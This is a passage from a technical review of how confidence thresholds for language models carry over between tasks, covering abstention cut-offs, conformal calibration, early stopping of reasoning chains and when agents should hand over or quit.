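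One remedy is to set the cut-off by rank. To run a search on 10% of questions, Wang and colleagues use the score that 10% of development questions exceed. Resetting the cut-off this way on each new task requires no labels and corrects for a change in only the scale of the scores, but not for a change in accuracy. If a rule in the worked example always accepted the highest-scoring 66% of answers, at most 30 of every 66 accepted answers could be right on the task with 30% accuracy, so the error rate would be at least 54.5%.

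### When the score's relation to correctness changes

Perplexity is the extreme case, since it ranked answers well on TriviaQA but worse than chance on CoQA in tests by Qiao and colleagues. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) provides a less extreme case, using language models that judge which of two responses people prefer. The method asks the judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders, averages the two probabilities and uses the entropy of the result as the uncertainty score. A judge that favours whichever response comes first therefore gets a high score.

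With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, this score had an AUROC of 0.81 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, but only 0.60 on JudgeBench, whose pairs test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The judge's accuracy also fell, from 87% to 60%. Even with a threshold chosen on JudgeBench itself, the judge could decide only 11% of the pairs within a 10% error limit, compared with 89% on RewardBench.

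A new prompt can have a similar effect on the same questions. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason in steps, the old threshold's error rate on ARC-Challenge rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, while its coverage fell from 87% to 67%. They attribute this to probability spreading more widely across the options, which is a change of scale. That change alone would make the threshold stricter, which should lower the error rate if the score still ranks answers well. Since the error rate rose, accuracy or the score's relation to correctness must have changed too.

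### Conformal calibration and exchangeability

Developers often want a threshold that guarantees, for example, that on average at most 10% of some kind of error will get through. *Conformal calibration* uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error on the next case below a target.

*CARE* uses a simple version to flag sentences in medical summaries that the source may not support. A summary counts as a failure if it contains an unsupported sentence without a flag. Using n labelled summaries, CARE picks the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

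(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the tolerated failure rate. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen summary as a failure in advance. With 350 labelled summaries and α = 15%, the threshold may leave at most 51 failures.

The guarantee depends on the labelled summaries and the next one being *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from a single source meet this condition. The next summary is then equally likely to be any of the 351. If at most 52 of them fail, its chance of being a failure is at most 52/351, which is just under 15%. (The full proof also requires that a stricter threshold never causes more failures. This holds here because extra flags cannot hide an error.)

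The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or the score is bad. A bad score only means that the system must flag more sentences. But the 52/351 figure no longer applies if the next summary comes from a source with longer or harder documents, because that summary is more likely than the others to be one of the failures.

Badshah and colleagues adapt the idea to the error rate among accepted answers. If a threshold accepts m calibration answers and k of them are wrong, their rule amounts to

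(k + 1) / m ≤ α,

and they choose the most permissive threshold that passes. With α = 10%, a threshold that lets through 20 wrong answers must accept at least 210 answers in total.

Contrary to their theorem, exchangeability is not enough to guarantee the target. For example, suppose the score is pure noise and the judge is wrong 15% of the time. Every threshold then has a true error rate of 15%, but the rule still accepts some answers whenever the ten most confident calibration answers are all right, which happens about 20% of the time. The proof fails because the threshold depends on the calibration answers but not on the new one, and a stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate among accepted answers. With real scores and matching data, the rule worked well, with average error rates at or below 10%.

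Salem and colleagues use a more cautious rule, based on an upper confidence bound like the one in the procedure Wu and colleagues adopted. With 95% confidence and a 10% error limit, a threshold must accept at least 29 calibration answers to pass, even if all are correct.

### Moving thresholds between benchmarks

Badshah and colleagues chose a threshold on one benchmark and applied it to another, for every ordered pair of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. They used 2,000 response pairs from each benchmark, with human preferences as the labels, a target error rate of 10% and four models as judges. They averaged the results over 500 random splits. The table gives coverage and then the error rate among accepted verdicts for Qwen2.5-32B.

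| Threshold chosen on | Tested on MT-Bench | Tested on RewardBench | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 50.6% / 10.0% | 67.4% / 3.5% | 50.5% / 9.0% |
| RewardBench | 98.0% / 19.3% | 98.2% / 9.8% | 97.7% / 20.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.2% / 10.7% | 71.3% / 3.8% | 55.2% / 9.9% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks for these judges. Across all four judges, thresholds set on RewardBench gave error rates between 14.9% and 20.3% on the other two benchmarks. Thresholds set on the harder benchmarks gave error rates of 3.5% to 6.7% on RewardBench, which is within the limit, but they rejected many good verdicts. With these thresholds, Qwen2.5-32B accepted about 70% of RewardBench pairs, when it could have accepted 98% within the limit.

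The judge's lower accuracy on Chatbot Arena explains most of the error above the 10% target. Qwen2.5-32B is right on 89.4% of RewardBench pairs but only 79.2% of Chatbot Arena pairs. The averages in the table imply that the RewardBench threshold accepts about 99% of right verdicts and 91% of wrong ones on RewardBench. If both shares stayed the same on Chatbot Arena, the formula for the error rate would give 19.4%, close to the measured 20.3%. Accepting every verdict would give 20.8%, so the transferred threshold barely reduced the error rate. The threshold was so permissive because the judge nearly met the 10% target on RewardBench without rejecting any verdicts.

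Badshah and colleagues conclude that thresholds transfer between benchmarks of similar difficulty, such as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and the results mostly support this. Thresholds from MT-Bench kept all four judges within the error limit on Chatbot Arena. With thresholds from Chatbot Arena, three of the four judges exceeded the limit on MT-Bench, with error rates of up to 12.2%. Each judge's accuracy on the two benchmarks differed by less than five percentage points.

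Salem and colleagues applied thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, to ARC-Challenge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of ARC questions with the MMLU-Pro threshold, compared with 69.5% with a threshold set on ARC. As with the judges, moving a threshold from a hard task to an easier one reduced coverage unnecessarily. Using 500 labelled ARC questions and no MMLU-Pro data brought coverage to 70.4%.

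Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions after the transfer, probably because there was no useful threshold to transfer. Both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no useful threshold met the 10% limit there. Salem and colleagues suggest a larger shift in these models' scores, but their own discussion of MMLU-Pro supports the simpler explanation. A second test, from the open-ended questions of NQ-Open to TriviaQA, also produced no answers. Thresholds chosen on TriviaQA itself did no better, so we can learn little about transfer from this test.

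Salem and colleagues found their clearest case of unsafe transfer when they moved a threshold from easy to hard questions within ARC-Challenge, using another model's score to define difficulty. With a threshold chosen on the easy questions, Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 23.3% on the hard ones.

### From English to other languages

Translation offers a cleaner comparison because the questions stay the same. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested models that return a probability for each answer an application offers, such as each category in a list. For each dataset, they used half of 500 English examples to adjust each model's probabilities and the other half to choose a threshold for a 5% error rate. They then applied the same adjustments and thresholds in eleven other languages.

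The two datasets gave different results. In XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On English test questions, the error rate among accepted decisions was between 2.3% and 5.1%. It rose to between 7.8% and 12.4% in German and French for all six models that Šuppa and Kopčan could assess, and it was higher still in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, which have less text on the web. One model, Kev-4B, averaged 22.4% across those four languages. A repeat with new questions gave 8.4% to 13.2% in German and French, so the first result was not due to the particular questions used.

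On MASSIVE, which sorts requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, error rates mostly stayed near 5%, but the models accepted fewer decisions. One model, Jev, accepted 46.8% of decisions in English and 10.8% in Swahili. Even with the threshold, Kev-4B's error rate in Swahili was almost 10 points above the target.

On MASSIVE, scores generally fell along with accuracy, and the English threshold rejected the doubtful cases. On XNLI, too many wrong answers kept high scores. A developer who had tested only MASSIVE would probably have concluded that English thresholds are safe but wasteful in other languages. Šuppa and Kopčan point out that their comparison cannot separate the effects of task and translation. Some XNLI errors may come from translated sentences that no longer fit the original label.

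Conformal methods failed in the same way on XNLI. Šuppa and Kopčan also used the English data to build sets of possible answers that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. For the same six models, the sets included the right answer 90% to 92% of the time in English but only 65% to 76% in the four languages with less web text.

### Why some thresholds carry over

CARE uses thresholds to decide which source sentences to show a clinician because a medical summary may have left out something important. In 19 of 20 transfers between datasets, the share of real omissions that the system failed to show stayed within the 15% limit. This looks like strong evidence against the claim that a fixed threshold shifts in meaning between tasks.

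Similarity between the datasets is a poor explanation, because they include doctor-patient conversations, chest X-ray reports and biomedical research articles, and the error rates varied considerably. In 9 of the 20 transfers, the error rate was higher than on the dataset that supplied the threshold. The threshold from chest X-ray reports missed 2.1% of omissions on those reports and 11.1% on research articles.

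The rates stayed within the 15% limit because each threshold missed only 2.1% to 10.3% of omissions on its own dataset, which left room for the rate to rise on others. CARE leaves this margin because it requires 95% confidence that a threshold's true error rate meets the target. SCOPE's thresholds had almost no margin, with error rates of 9.8% to 10.0% against a limit of 10%, because SCOPE accepts as many answers as the limit allows.

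A threshold whose error rate starts well below the limit can tolerate a large drop in accuracy. In the worked example, 3% of the answers the threshold accepts are wrong when accuracy is 80%. If it keeps accepting 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, accuracy can fall to 53% before the error rate reaches the 10% limit. A threshold that starts at exactly 10% exceeds the limit as soon as accuracy falls at all.

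This slack in CARE's omission thresholds means more reading for clinicians. On three of the five datasets, the thresholds show them between 62% and 72% of the source sentences, even without any transfer. A rule that shows most of a document will miss little on almost any dataset. CARE still recommends recalibration for each new setting.

The flags for unsupported sentences had less slack, and they did break their limit. On a hospital's private discharge summaries, the failure rate was 12.7% when calibration and test documents came from random splits. It rose to 17.5% when the threshold came from short documents and the test documents were long. Longer documents offer more chances for a failure. If each sentence independently has a 0.5% chance of being an unflagged error, 10% of 20-sentence summaries fail but 18% of 40-sentence summaries do. (Repeated checks of a threshold during a long chain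 of reasoning multiply the chances of error in the same way.)

Salem and colleagues found that slack also explained much of the success of their own method, which sets separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, with a shared threshold as a fallback. Under the mix with more hard questions, Qwen3-4B answered 35% of questions, and the error rate in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10% in only 1% of trials. A single threshold that answered the same share of questions did equally well, so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions, and the separate thresholds added little in that test.

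Similarity between tasks matters in the other cases. SCOPE's thresholds transferred between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena with small errors because the judges had similar accuracy on both. When accuracy differs, whether the original task was harder or easier matters more than the size of the difference, since a threshold from a harder task usually rejects too much. Developers can check accuracy with a modest number of labelled questions from the new task. Without labels, they cannot know how large a margin below the error limit they need. The chest X-ray threshold stayed within its limit after a fivefold rise in error only because the error rate started at 2.1%, and the same rise from 4% would have exceeded the limit.

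## Thresholds for stopping a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer early and then write thousands more tokens before giving it. Most rules for stopping them sooner compare a confidence score with a fixed threshold, as abstention rules do, but repeat the comparison many times on the same question. The number of comparisons depends on how long the model reasons, so the threshold can also fail on a new task because the reasoning there is longer or shorter.

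### Stopping on a confident trial answer

DEER, short for dynamic early exit in reasoning, is a typical rule of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction.
2. The system pauses the reasoning and adds a prompt that makes the model give a final answer at once.
3. The system computes a confidence score from the probabilities of the tokens in this trial answer.
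4. If the score exceeds the cut-off, the system stops and returns an answer. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and lets the reasoning continue to the next "Wait".

*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) compared DEER with full-length reasoning. The table shows the results for two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

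| Model | Dataset | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with DEER | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 96.7% | 96.4% | 54% |
| Qwen3-14B | GPQA | 65.2% | 56.0% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 90.7% | 89.5% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPQA | 47.4% | 47.0% | 12% |

With Qwen3-14B, DEER cut more than half of the reasoning on both datasets, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points on one and 9.2 on the other. The DeepSeek model's accuracy barely fell on GPQA, mainly because DEER cut so little of its reasoning there.

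Adjusting the cut-off does not always help. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five cut-offs from 0.93 to 0.97 with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, even strict cut-offs had high failure rates. On GPQA, failures became rarer only when the rule saved few tokens.

One cause is that a model can be confident in a wrong answer partway through its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that how often this happens depends on the dataset and the model. Such answers were common on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, even when the study counted only large gains in confidence. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b made markedly fewer intermediate guesses than the other models.

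Confidence can still work well as a stopping signal. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations. Stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. The probe's confidence also tracked accuracy on GPQA, so its calibration carried over, but the savings figure is for MMLU only.

### Giving up on unproductive reasoning

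DEER has no way to stop a chain whose confidence never reaches the threshold. This uses a lot of compute, because failed attempts tend to be long. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B used about 12,000 tokens on average when its answer was right and more than 25,000 when it was wrong.

Hosseini and colleagues' method, CoDE-Stop, adds a condition for giving up. It keeps a confidence cut-off, which starts at 0.925 and stays at 0.95 from the second check onwards. It also counts a check as unstable when

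2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55,

where cᵢ is the confidence at check i. The left-hand side is what the confidence would be at the next check if the latest change continued. A fall from 0.7 to 0.6 gives 0.5 and counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.7 and does not. Each unstable check adds 1 + ln(T/Tᵢ) to a running total, where T is the current length of the reasoning in tokens and Tᵢ was its length at that check. Early instability therefore counts for more. The system stops when the total reaches a limit τ.

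If a share p of checks is unstable, the expected total after K checks is roughly 2pK, so longer chains build up larger totals even when p is the same. Hosseini and colleagues therefore set the limit τ on 40 competition problems and rescaled it for each benchmark in proportion to the average number of checks, which takes a few unlabelled runs to estimate. For the DeepSeek model, this gave a limit of 7.6 on GSM8K and 90.7 on AIME. Across four models and four benchmarks, accuracy with the rescaled limits was at most 1.9 points below accuracy with limits tuned on each benchmark.

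Rescaling τ doesn't change the confidence cut-off, though. CoDE-Stop lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on GPQA from 65.2% to 54.2%, and accuracy was still only 53.9% when τ was tuned on GPQA. The confidence cut-off is probably the cause, since DEER had a similar loss and has no rule for giving up.

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled questions to choose two thresholds. The upper one works like DEER's cut-off. The lower one rises as the model uses up its token budget, so the model's confidence must keep rising for a chain to continue. Which threshold saves more tokens depends on the questions. When three quarters of them were too hard for the model, the upper threshold alone saved few tokens, because many chains never reached it.

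The developer sets a limit on the share of questions where an early stop gives a wrong answer. The method measures this share on labelled questions, adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, and accepts a threshold only if the sum is within the limit. With 50 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 17 percentage points, so no threshold can pass a 10% limit, even one that makes no errors. A threshold that makes no errors would need 150 questions to pass.

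As with CARE, the margin probably helps the thresholds carry over to new datasets. When Wang, Suresh and colleagues calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, using AIME and GPQA, error rates stayed within the limits with the margin but went well over without it. But the lower threshold became less reliable when it was calibrated on short chains and tested on long ones, because its shape depends on the expected length.

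### The cost of checking repeatedly

Suppose each check wrongly stops the reasoning 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong stop in n checks is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 10 checks and 63% for 100. A task with longer reasoning therefore has a higher error rate even if the score is equally good at every check.

Differences of this size occur in practice. In Hosseini and colleagues' tests, the DeepSeek model averaged 8.3 reasoning steps on GSM8K and 98.8 on AIME, with a possible check at the end of each step. Chains of those lengths would have an 8% and a 63% chance of a wrong stop. Qwen3-4B averaged 2.5 steps on GSM8K and 14.4 on AIME, which would give chances of 2% and 13%.

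Real checks are correlated, since a model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer at one check often still does at the next. In the extreme case, every chain that stops wrongly does so at the first check, so further checks add no risk and the chance of a wrong stop stays at 1%. Most real chains probably fall between this case and full independence.

If developers know the number of checks, m, they can make each one stricter. For independent checks, the Šidák correction gives each check an error rate of

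1 − (1 − α)^(1/m),

where α is the limit for the whole chain. Keeping the total at 5% requires an error rate of about 0.5% per check for 10 checks and 0.05% for 100. But the length of a chain is hard to know before the model has written it.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one method that uses this correction and another that avoids it. Both are meant to stop the reasoning when a question has no answer, for example because it omits a necessary number. Every 250 tokens, the system measures how often phrases such as "missing information" have appeared in the reasoning so far. A false stop is a stop on a question that does have an answer.

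Maxwise, the method without the correction, records each calibration chain's highest score across all checks and sets the threshold from these maxima. With 200 chains and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 191st smallest maximum. The checks can depend on each other in any way, because each chain contributes only one number. The method still assumes that new chains resemble the calibration chains, including in length.

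Xie and colleagues calibrated stopping thresholds on GSM8K with a 5% limit and tested them on four other sets of mathematics questions. The table gives the false-stop rates for three signals, averaged over the models tested. GSM-MC consists of GSM8K problems. Reasoning chains tend to be shorter on UMWP, and longer on MiP and the mathematics parts of MMLU, than on GSM8K.

| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
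|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEER's confidence score | 5.1% | 2.1% | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Length of the reasoning | 4.5% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 12.9% |
| Frequency of uncertainty phrases | 5.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

Calibrating on the maximum did not keep DEER's score within the limit on the tasks with longer chains. The phrase frequency stayed close to the limit or below it, perhaps because it averages over all the text so far, so late fluctuations have little effect on it. It also detected more of the unanswerable questions, stopping on 49% to 75% of them, compared with 19% to 62% for DEER's score.

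### CES: evidence as a series of bets

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a rule called CES that allows any number of checks and uses no labelled questions. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often someone looks at it. (*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes a related approach, treating early stopping as the detection of a change in the model's entropy, with a limit on false alarms.)

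The idea comes from gambling. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each check that the signal will be above its recent trend. Wealth then changes according to

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜφₜ),

where λₜ is the bet, between 0 and 0.5, and φₜ is the evidence, between −1 and 1. The rule must fix the bet before it observes the evidence.

For the decision to accept the current answer, the evidence is the gap between the signal sₜ and a slow-moving average of its own past:

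φₜ = sₜ − eₜ, where eₜ = 0.05sₜ + 0.95eₜ₋₁.

A signal of 0.9 against a trend of 0.7 gives the same evidence as 0.5 against 0.3. The evidence therefore stays the same if a new task raises every value by the same amount, but a fixed threshold would stop the reasoning too early.

Now suppose the signal has no tendency to exceed its trend, so that the expected evidence is never above zero, whatever has happened so far. The gambler cannot expect to make money. *Ville's inequality* then gives

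P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler quits once their wealth reaches 1/α. Their expected final wealth is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 1/α were greater than α, those cases alone would contribute more than α × 1/α = 1 to that expected wealth, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on the number of checks, so the bound is the same for 10 checks as for 100.

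CES accepts the current answer once wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05. If the bet is always 0.5 and the evidence always 0.4, wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. It is 18.5 after 16 steps and 22.2 after 17, so the rule stops at step 17. With evidence of 0.2, the rule would stop at step 32.

In practice, CES adjusts the bet using past evidence:

λₜ = Σφ / (1 + Σφ²), kept between 0 and 0.5,

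with both sums running over the earlier steps. The first bet is always zero because there is no earlier evidence. In the example, the bet reaches 0.5 at the third step, and the rule stops at step 18 instead of 17. Real evidence would also shrink as the average caught up with the signal, unless the signal kept rising.

The system uses a separate wealth process to determine when to give up. The evidence for this process is 1 when the signal falls, −1 when it rises and 0 when it stays the same. If this wealth reaches its own limit first, the system abstains or hands the question over.

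### How well CES works

Lee and colleagues tested CES with three models on four mathematics datasets: AIME, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and DeepScaler. They compared it with the Conformal Thinking rule, which they calibrated on 50 labelled questions. Both rules required the model to give a trial answer after every paragraph of reasoning. The team's best signal, *stability*, is the number of consecutive trial answers that agree, capped at eight and divided by eight.

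The table gives average accuracy when each rule could use at most half the tokens of full reasoning. Full reasoning had an accuracy of 0.726. The token counts include the trial answers.

| Actions allowed | Conformal rule with stability | CES with stability |
|---|---|---|
| Accept early or give up early | 0.415 | 0.574 |
| Accept early only | 0.538 | 0.567 |

CES's large lead in the first row comes mostly from the conformal rule's lower threshold, which lets it give up early. Allowing both rules to give up early reduced the conformal rule's accuracy by 12 points but hardly changed CES's. When both could only accept early, CES led by 3 points. It led the best conformal version, which used the entropy of the first answer token, by 2 points.

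These figures use the best setting tried for each rule within the token limit. CES needs no labelled questions to run, but a developer still has to choose α without knowing how many tokens that value will save on a new task.

Lee and colleagues tested transfer by calibrating the conformal rule on Qwen3-8B's AIME answers and applying it to other models on AIME and to Qwen3-8B on the other datasets. The thresholds were often too strict, so the models reasoned for longer than necessary. For low error limits, 50 questions were often too few to find any threshold, a problem of sample size rather than transfer. CES needed no recalibration and balanced accuracy and token use better in both kinds of transfer.

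With other signals, CES was less accurate than the conformal rule when tokens were scarce. At 20% of the tokens, with both actions allowed, CES scored 0.131 with token confidence and the conformal rule scored 0.214. With answer entropy, the scores were 0.158 and 0.286. These signals often rise quickly and then level off near their maximum. A confidence that stays at 0.95 would meet a threshold of 0.9 immediately, but it gives CES almost no evidence because it never rises above its own trend.

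Most of the evidence is from mathematics. In smaller tests, CES with the stability signal was also more accurate than the conformal rule on GPQA, though by only 0.001 at 20% of the tokens. On CRUXEval-O, where models predict the output of short Python functions, CES had an accuracy of 0.289 at 20% of the tokens, compared with 0.339 for the conformal rule, but it was ahead at 40% and above. All these tasks have short answers that a program can compare, and stability would be much harder to measure for an essay or a long piece of code.

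The more serious limit is that the guarantee covers false alarms about the signal, not wrong answers. A model that repeats a wrong answer 20 times produces the same stability evidence as one that repeats a right answer.

The same α therefore has very different effects on different tasks. With α = 0.1, early acceptance lost 20% of the answers Qwen3-8B would eventually have got right on MATH-500 and 54% on AIME. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the loss ranged from 19% to 61%. Lowering α to 0.01 reduced the average loss from 36% to 19%.

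Even the guarantee about the signal is weak here, because stability rises whenever the model keeps repeating an answer, which breaks the assumption behind Ville's inequality. Lee and colleagues prove a looser bound of αc for this case, where c is at least the expected final wealth. They measured values of c from 158 to 1,118 for early acceptance. At α = 0.01, the bound is above 1 for every combination, so it doesn't limit the probability.

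### When continuing can damage a right answer

Some systems check and repair a finished answer instead of extending the reasoning. A verifier judges the answer, a repairer rewrites it if the verifier rejects it, and the cycle repeats. A strict confidence threshold can do harm in these systems because it sends more correct answers to be rewritten.

In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a stress test on 500 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-3B. They gave the repairer a corrupted copy of each problem, with altered numbers or conditions, while the verifier used the original. Confidence was the share of eight verifier votes that accepted the answer. Stopping at a confidence of 0.85 left 56% of the final answers valid, compared with 70% with no repair. Five rounds of repair on every answer left 12% valid.

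A threshold of 0.85 requires at least seven of the eight votes. The verifier accepted a right answer on about 82% of votes. If the votes were independent, 43% of right answers would get fewer than seven votes and go to the repairer. The repairer broke 79% of the right answers it received and fixed only 32% of the wrong ones.

Better calibration alone would not make 0.85 a sensible threshold in this test. Let b be the probability that the current answer is right, f the chance that repair fixes a wrong answer, and d the chance that it damages a right one. Repair changes the probability of a right answer by

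(1 − b)f − bd,

which is positive only when b < f/(f + d). In the stress test, this break-even point was 0.289. With an uncorrupted problem, where the repairer fixed 42% of wrong answers and damaged 2% of right ones, it was 0.954. An answer with an 85% chance of being right is worth repairing in the second case but not in the first.

Wu, Shen and colleagues built this comparison into a rule called VRR-Stop, which estimates b from the votes and uses up to 300 labelled repairs to estimate f and d. It left 72% of answers valid in the stress test, not clearly better than the 70% with no repair. With Llama-3-8B as both the model and the verifier, the votes barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and VRR-Stop left only 22% valid, against 80% with no repair. A more cautious version, which replaces an answer only if the new one gets at least five more votes, left 79% valid.

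## Predicting failure versus predicting whether an action helps

The chance that an answer is right was not enough to decide whether to repair it. The same problem arises when deciding whether to search, hand the task over or call in other models. A risk score estimates how likely the model is to fail, but the decision also depends on how well the alternative would do.

### Action benefit

The *action benefit* of taking action a in state h is

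B(a, h) = Q(a, h) − Q(continue, h),

where Q is the expected outcome of each option, costs included. If the only choice is between acting and continuing, the system should act when the benefit is above zero. With more options, it should choose the one with the highest Q.

Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a household task, −1 for failing and 0 for quitting. Handing over to an expert subtracts 0.05 from the score. In each of two states, A and B, the agent has an 82% chance of failing if it continues. In A, the agent is searching the wrong room, and an expert would succeed 90% of the time. In B, the agent has probably done something irreversible, and an expert would do no better.

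| State | Risk of failure | Continue | Hand over | Quit | Benefit of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | +1.39 |
| B | 82% | −0.64 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.05 |

The system should hand over in A and quit in B, but a threshold on risk treats the two states alike, wherever the developer sets it. If A and B are equally common, the best rule that uses only the risk is to hand over in both, which averages 0.03, compared with 0.375 for the right choices. *Calibration Is Not Control*, which uses a similar pair of states, points out that this loss remains even when the risk estimate is perfect.

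A threshold on risk is enough if the action works equally well on every question. The earlier cut-offs rely on this condition. Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for abstaining, and the cut-off for handing a question to a stronger model uses the same probability of that model being right for every question.

### What recalibration can change

Recalibrating the risk score cannot separate A from B, since both would receive the same new score. More generally, a strictly increasing recalibration leaves the available threshold policies unchanged. Let s(h) be the score and T a continuous, strictly increasing function. For any threshold t,

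s(h) > t exactly when T(s(h)) > T(t).

Because T is increasing, s(h) is above t exactly when T(s(h)) is above T(t). A threshold of t on the old score therefore selects the same cases as a threshold of T(t) on the new one. Conversely, any threshold on the new score either equals T(t) for some t or lies outside the range of T, in which case the policy always acts or never acts. The old score allows both of those policies too. The best threshold policy is therefore equally good before and after recalibration.

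Recalibration still matters if the developer keeps a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, or uses the probability in a cost formula. It can also correct a change of scale on a new task, but it cannot change how the cases are ranked.

*Calibration Is Not Control* tested this on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 after the thresholds were chosen again. For a separate score trained to predict failure, regret stayed at 0.358 with Platt scaling but rose to 0.462 with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, so it gives many different scores the same value and removes some of the available thresholds.

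### Running every option from the same state

An ordinary log contains only the outcome of the action the agent took. To measure action benefit, *Calibration Is Not Control* ran every option from the same state:

1. Run the agent on a task and pick a state along the way.
2. Replay the recorded steps to return to that state, and check that each step matches the original.
3. Run each option from there to its end. The options are to continue, to hand over to ALFWorld's built-in planner, and to quit.
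4. Use the outcomes to train a controller that sees only what happened before the decision.

The main experiment changed only the training label. The 26 input features, the kind of random forest and the procedure for choosing two thresholds stayed the same. The table gives the average regret over 26 runs.

| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
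| The outcome of continuing | 0.451 |
| The benefit of handing over | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 |
| The outcome of handing over | 0.094 |

The benefit was not the best label because the agent could also quit. A benefit of 0.3 could mean outcomes of 0.8 and 0.5, or of −0.2 and −0.5, and in the second case the agent should quit. Predicting both outcomes separately avoids this ambiguity and gave the lowest regret, 0.069.

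States like A and B were common. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Better thresholds on the failure score would not have closed the gap, because regret was still 0.275 even with thresholds chosen on the test outcomes.

The result depends on having a capable expert, though. When the expert took only two or three steps and then stopped, every single-number label about handing over did worse on average than the failure label, and only the pair of predictions did better.

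Running the extra branches roughly doubles data collection time. In a separate ALFWorld test with four actions, running only a quarter of them, chosen where the model was most uncertain, kept 92% of the improvement.

### New household tasks and other benchmarks

The controllers then ran on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. Each run scored 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, minus 0.05 for a handover and 0.01 for every step.

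| Policy | Success | Handed over | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Quit after one step | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |
| Threshold on failure risk | 37% | 48% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on the outcomes of each action | 45% | 35% | 0.020 |

The trained controller succeeded more often than the risk threshold and needed fewer handovers, and its average outcome was higher in all six runs. But its average outcome was only 0.030 higher than that of quitting after one step, and the study gives no confidence interval for that difference. The risk threshold had a worse outcome than quitting. The outcome comparisons depend heavily on the penalty for failure, so the success rates are easier to interpret.

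The test tasks were new, but the controller had trained on other ALFWorld tasks with the same expert. The test therefore shows that the controller can handle what this report calls new questions, but not that it can handle a held-out task.

Training on action outcomes helped much less on benchmarks other than ALFWorld. Compared with a threshold on failure risk, it cut regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld, 0.076 on ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.019 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The interval for HotpotQA included zero. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the only intervention was to have the same model answer again with a calculation or a search, which leaves little to gain from choosing well.

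To check this explanation, *Calibration Is Not Control* replaced the second attempt with the correct answer. The improvement rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA, so weak interventions may explain the small gain on GSM8K better than the one on HotpotQA. An intervention that always succeeds works equally well everywhere, so a threshold on the true risk would be enough to decide when to intervene. Even the GSM8K result is therefore not evidence that the risk score lacked information.

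### Accurate critics that do damage

A system can predict an agent's failures accurately and still make the agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks from its two training benchmarks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

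On HotpotQA, even the best version of the system lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%. It lowered Qwen-3-8B's from 57.0% to 54.7% and left GLM-4.7's unchanged at 70.3%. Recalibrating the critic changed these success rates by at most two percentage points.

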